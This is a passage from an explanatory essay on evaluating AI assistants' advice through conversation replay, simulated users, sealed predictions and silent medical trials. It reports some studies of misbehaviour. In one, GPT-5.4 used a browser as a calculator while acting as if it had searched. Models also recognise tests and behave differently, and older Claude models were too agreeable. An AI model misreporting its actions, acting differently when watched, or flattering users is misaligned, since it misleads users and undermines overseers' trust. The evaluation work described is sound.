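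Another option is to keep the recorded conversation up to some point and regenerate only the next reply. *CONFETTI* (2025), a test of assistants that use tools, warns that a model may then pick up the style and even the solution from correct earlier turns, which inflates its later scores. A replay that began after the woman's March answer would have a similar problem, because the list in the conversation would already include the thyroid.

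Replaying a conversation with a different model is even riskier. In *TurnFlow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had models help simulated users whose requirements changed during the conversation. They picked cases where one model had passed and another had failed, then gave each model material from the other's conversation.

| What the model received | Failures that became passes | Passes that became failures | Verdicts that changed when a model replayed its own conversation |
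|---|---|---|---|
| The user's messages from the other conversation | 45.8% | 54.2% | 3.6% |
| Everything before the final answer | 62.5% | 60.4% | 0% |

The assistant had evidently influenced the messages the user wrote to it. If the woman's original model is still available, her later messages are probably safe to reuse for as long as the replies stay close to the originals. With a substitute model, the result may reflect the first assistant as much as the second. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) also found measurable changes when a new model took over only for the last turn, and the models' separate test scores didn't predict those changes.

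Merging all her messages into one would avoid the mismatch but make the task easier. In Chen and colleagues' study, models could solve many of the cases they had consistently failed when given all the facts at once.

Testers can also simulate the user. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes simulated customers for a card delivery assistant. The developers used 4,000 real conversations to set them up and kept another 4,000 to check the results. A simulated version of the woman would need to know only what she knew in March and follow a policy on what to reveal, because volunteering that she is freezing cold would give the assistant the key clue. When Chen and colleagues let a language model play the user freely, it sometimes revealed facts at the wrong time. They got better results when fixed rules decided what the user did next and the model chose only the wording. For the woman, one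 rule might be to mention the cold only if the assistant asks about it.

Nobody can now establish whether she would have mentioned it, least of all by asking her. The fairest course is usually to replay the first answer and judge the rest of the conversation from the transcript.

### Real conversations replayed by AI companies

OpenAI replays conversations to predict how a new model will behave before releasing it. Williams and colleagues kept real ChatGPT conversations up to one of the user's messages, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred. For the kinds whose frequency later changed by at least half, the replays correctly predicted a rise or a fall 84% of the time. For the kinds that OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts also covered, the replays were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

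In one case, the replays badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 in 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, since a perfect replay would have reproduced the real rates. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live product, and the age of the conversations mattered less. If the two environments had matched, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. So a tester can use the right model and the right words and still get the wrong behaviour, especially when the assistant uses tools. Any company that replays past advice should first run this check on conversations whose real answers it has.

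Using real messages also helps because models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. A detector classified 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional test conversations. The replays were much closer to real conversations, within a factor of 2.6 on this and two related measures. Someone replaying the woman's question should therefore send her message unchanged, without saying it is an experiment.

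Anthropic uses replay to test whether newer models can correct a conversation that has gone wrong. It had them continue real conversations about suicide and mental health that users had shared with the company, some of which older Claude models had handled badly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and Opus 4.1 36%. Anthropic says these figures don't show how well a model would handle such a conversation from the start, because the model reads the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them.

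Earlier replies in a conversation can make a large difference to later ones. When Opus 4.5 continued conversations in which older models may have been too agreeable, it corrected course only 10% of the time. But in fresh conversations with an automated tester, the newer models showed 70% to 85% less of this behaviour than Opus 4.1. Anthropic attributes the 10% rate partly to a choice to make Opus 4.5 push back less.

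### Recording advice before the outcome

Keeping a dated log when the assistant gives its advice avoids much of this reconstruction. The log needs to include the full conversation, the model's name, the attached files, any search results and a copy of the assistant's memory. Recording these takes a few minutes at the time, but recreating them months later can be impossible. A reviewer with the log can still be swayed by the outcome, but can check what the assistant said and replay the question much more accurately.

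Sealing a prediction also protects it against later editing. The person making it can compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file, and give the code to someone else. Once the outcome is known, they share the file, and anyone can check it against the code. Ma and colleagues use such a code to show that the instructions for their search filter haven't changed. But the recipient can't tell from a hash how many other predictions the person sealed. Someone could seal six diagnoses and open only the correct one, so the recipient should count the codes they receive.

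Dated predictions can be useful even when the plan changes, as OpenAI's study shows. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then improved their software and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. After looking, they found a mistake in the calculations for the difficult prompts and a misbehaviour rate for the previous model that had been entered as 74 in 100,000 instead of 267.7.

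After the team corrected the mistakes, its method looked worse. The method's advantage over the difficult prompts went from clear (p = 0.006) to borderline (p = 0.047), and the team found no support for the idea that it beat a forecast of no change. Both sets of forecasts were dated, so readers can check which changes came before the results and which came after, rather than relying on the team's honesty.

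Some forecasting tests ask models about events that haven't happened yet, so there is no outcome to leak. Ma and colleagues point out that each question works only once and that web pages change between rounds, which makes it hard to tell whether a better score means a better model. A replay lets testers reuse the question, but the outcome may leak.

For medical advice, the equivalent is a silent trial. The system answers real cases as they arrive, but nobody involved in the patient's care sees the answers. Doctors treat the patients as usual, and the testers later compare the stored answers with what happened. Each answer is written before the outcome and kept hidden, so neither can influence the other. In ordinary use, an answer can affect the outcome, because a patient told their symptoms are only stress may never have the blood test that would prove the assistant wrong.

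Suppose a clinic ran a silent trial with 1,000 tired patients, and 20 of them turned out to have an underactive thyroid. The assistant had put the thyroid first for 6 of those 20, or 30%, the same share as in the replay with the March memory. The standard error is larger, at about 10 points, but the cases come from 20 different people. Fifty replays of one woman's question provide good evidence about how the assistant answers that question, but very little about how it answers anyone else's.

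A silent trial also counts false alarms. If the assistant ranked thyroid disease first for 6 patients who had it and 49 of the 980 who didn't, only 11% of those 55 patients would have the disease. Replaying a case that turned out to be thyroid disease, however many times, can't produce that figure.

Silent trials are slow, and the clinic might have to wait so long for 20 thyroid cases that the model is about to be retired. Since no patient sees the answers, the trial can't test follow-up questions or show whether the advice would have helped anyone. The clinic also needs a rule for when to disclose an answer, in case the assistant notices an emergency that the doctors have missed. But the clinic would end up with 1,000 dated cases, each with everything the assistant received, and could replay them all on the next model.
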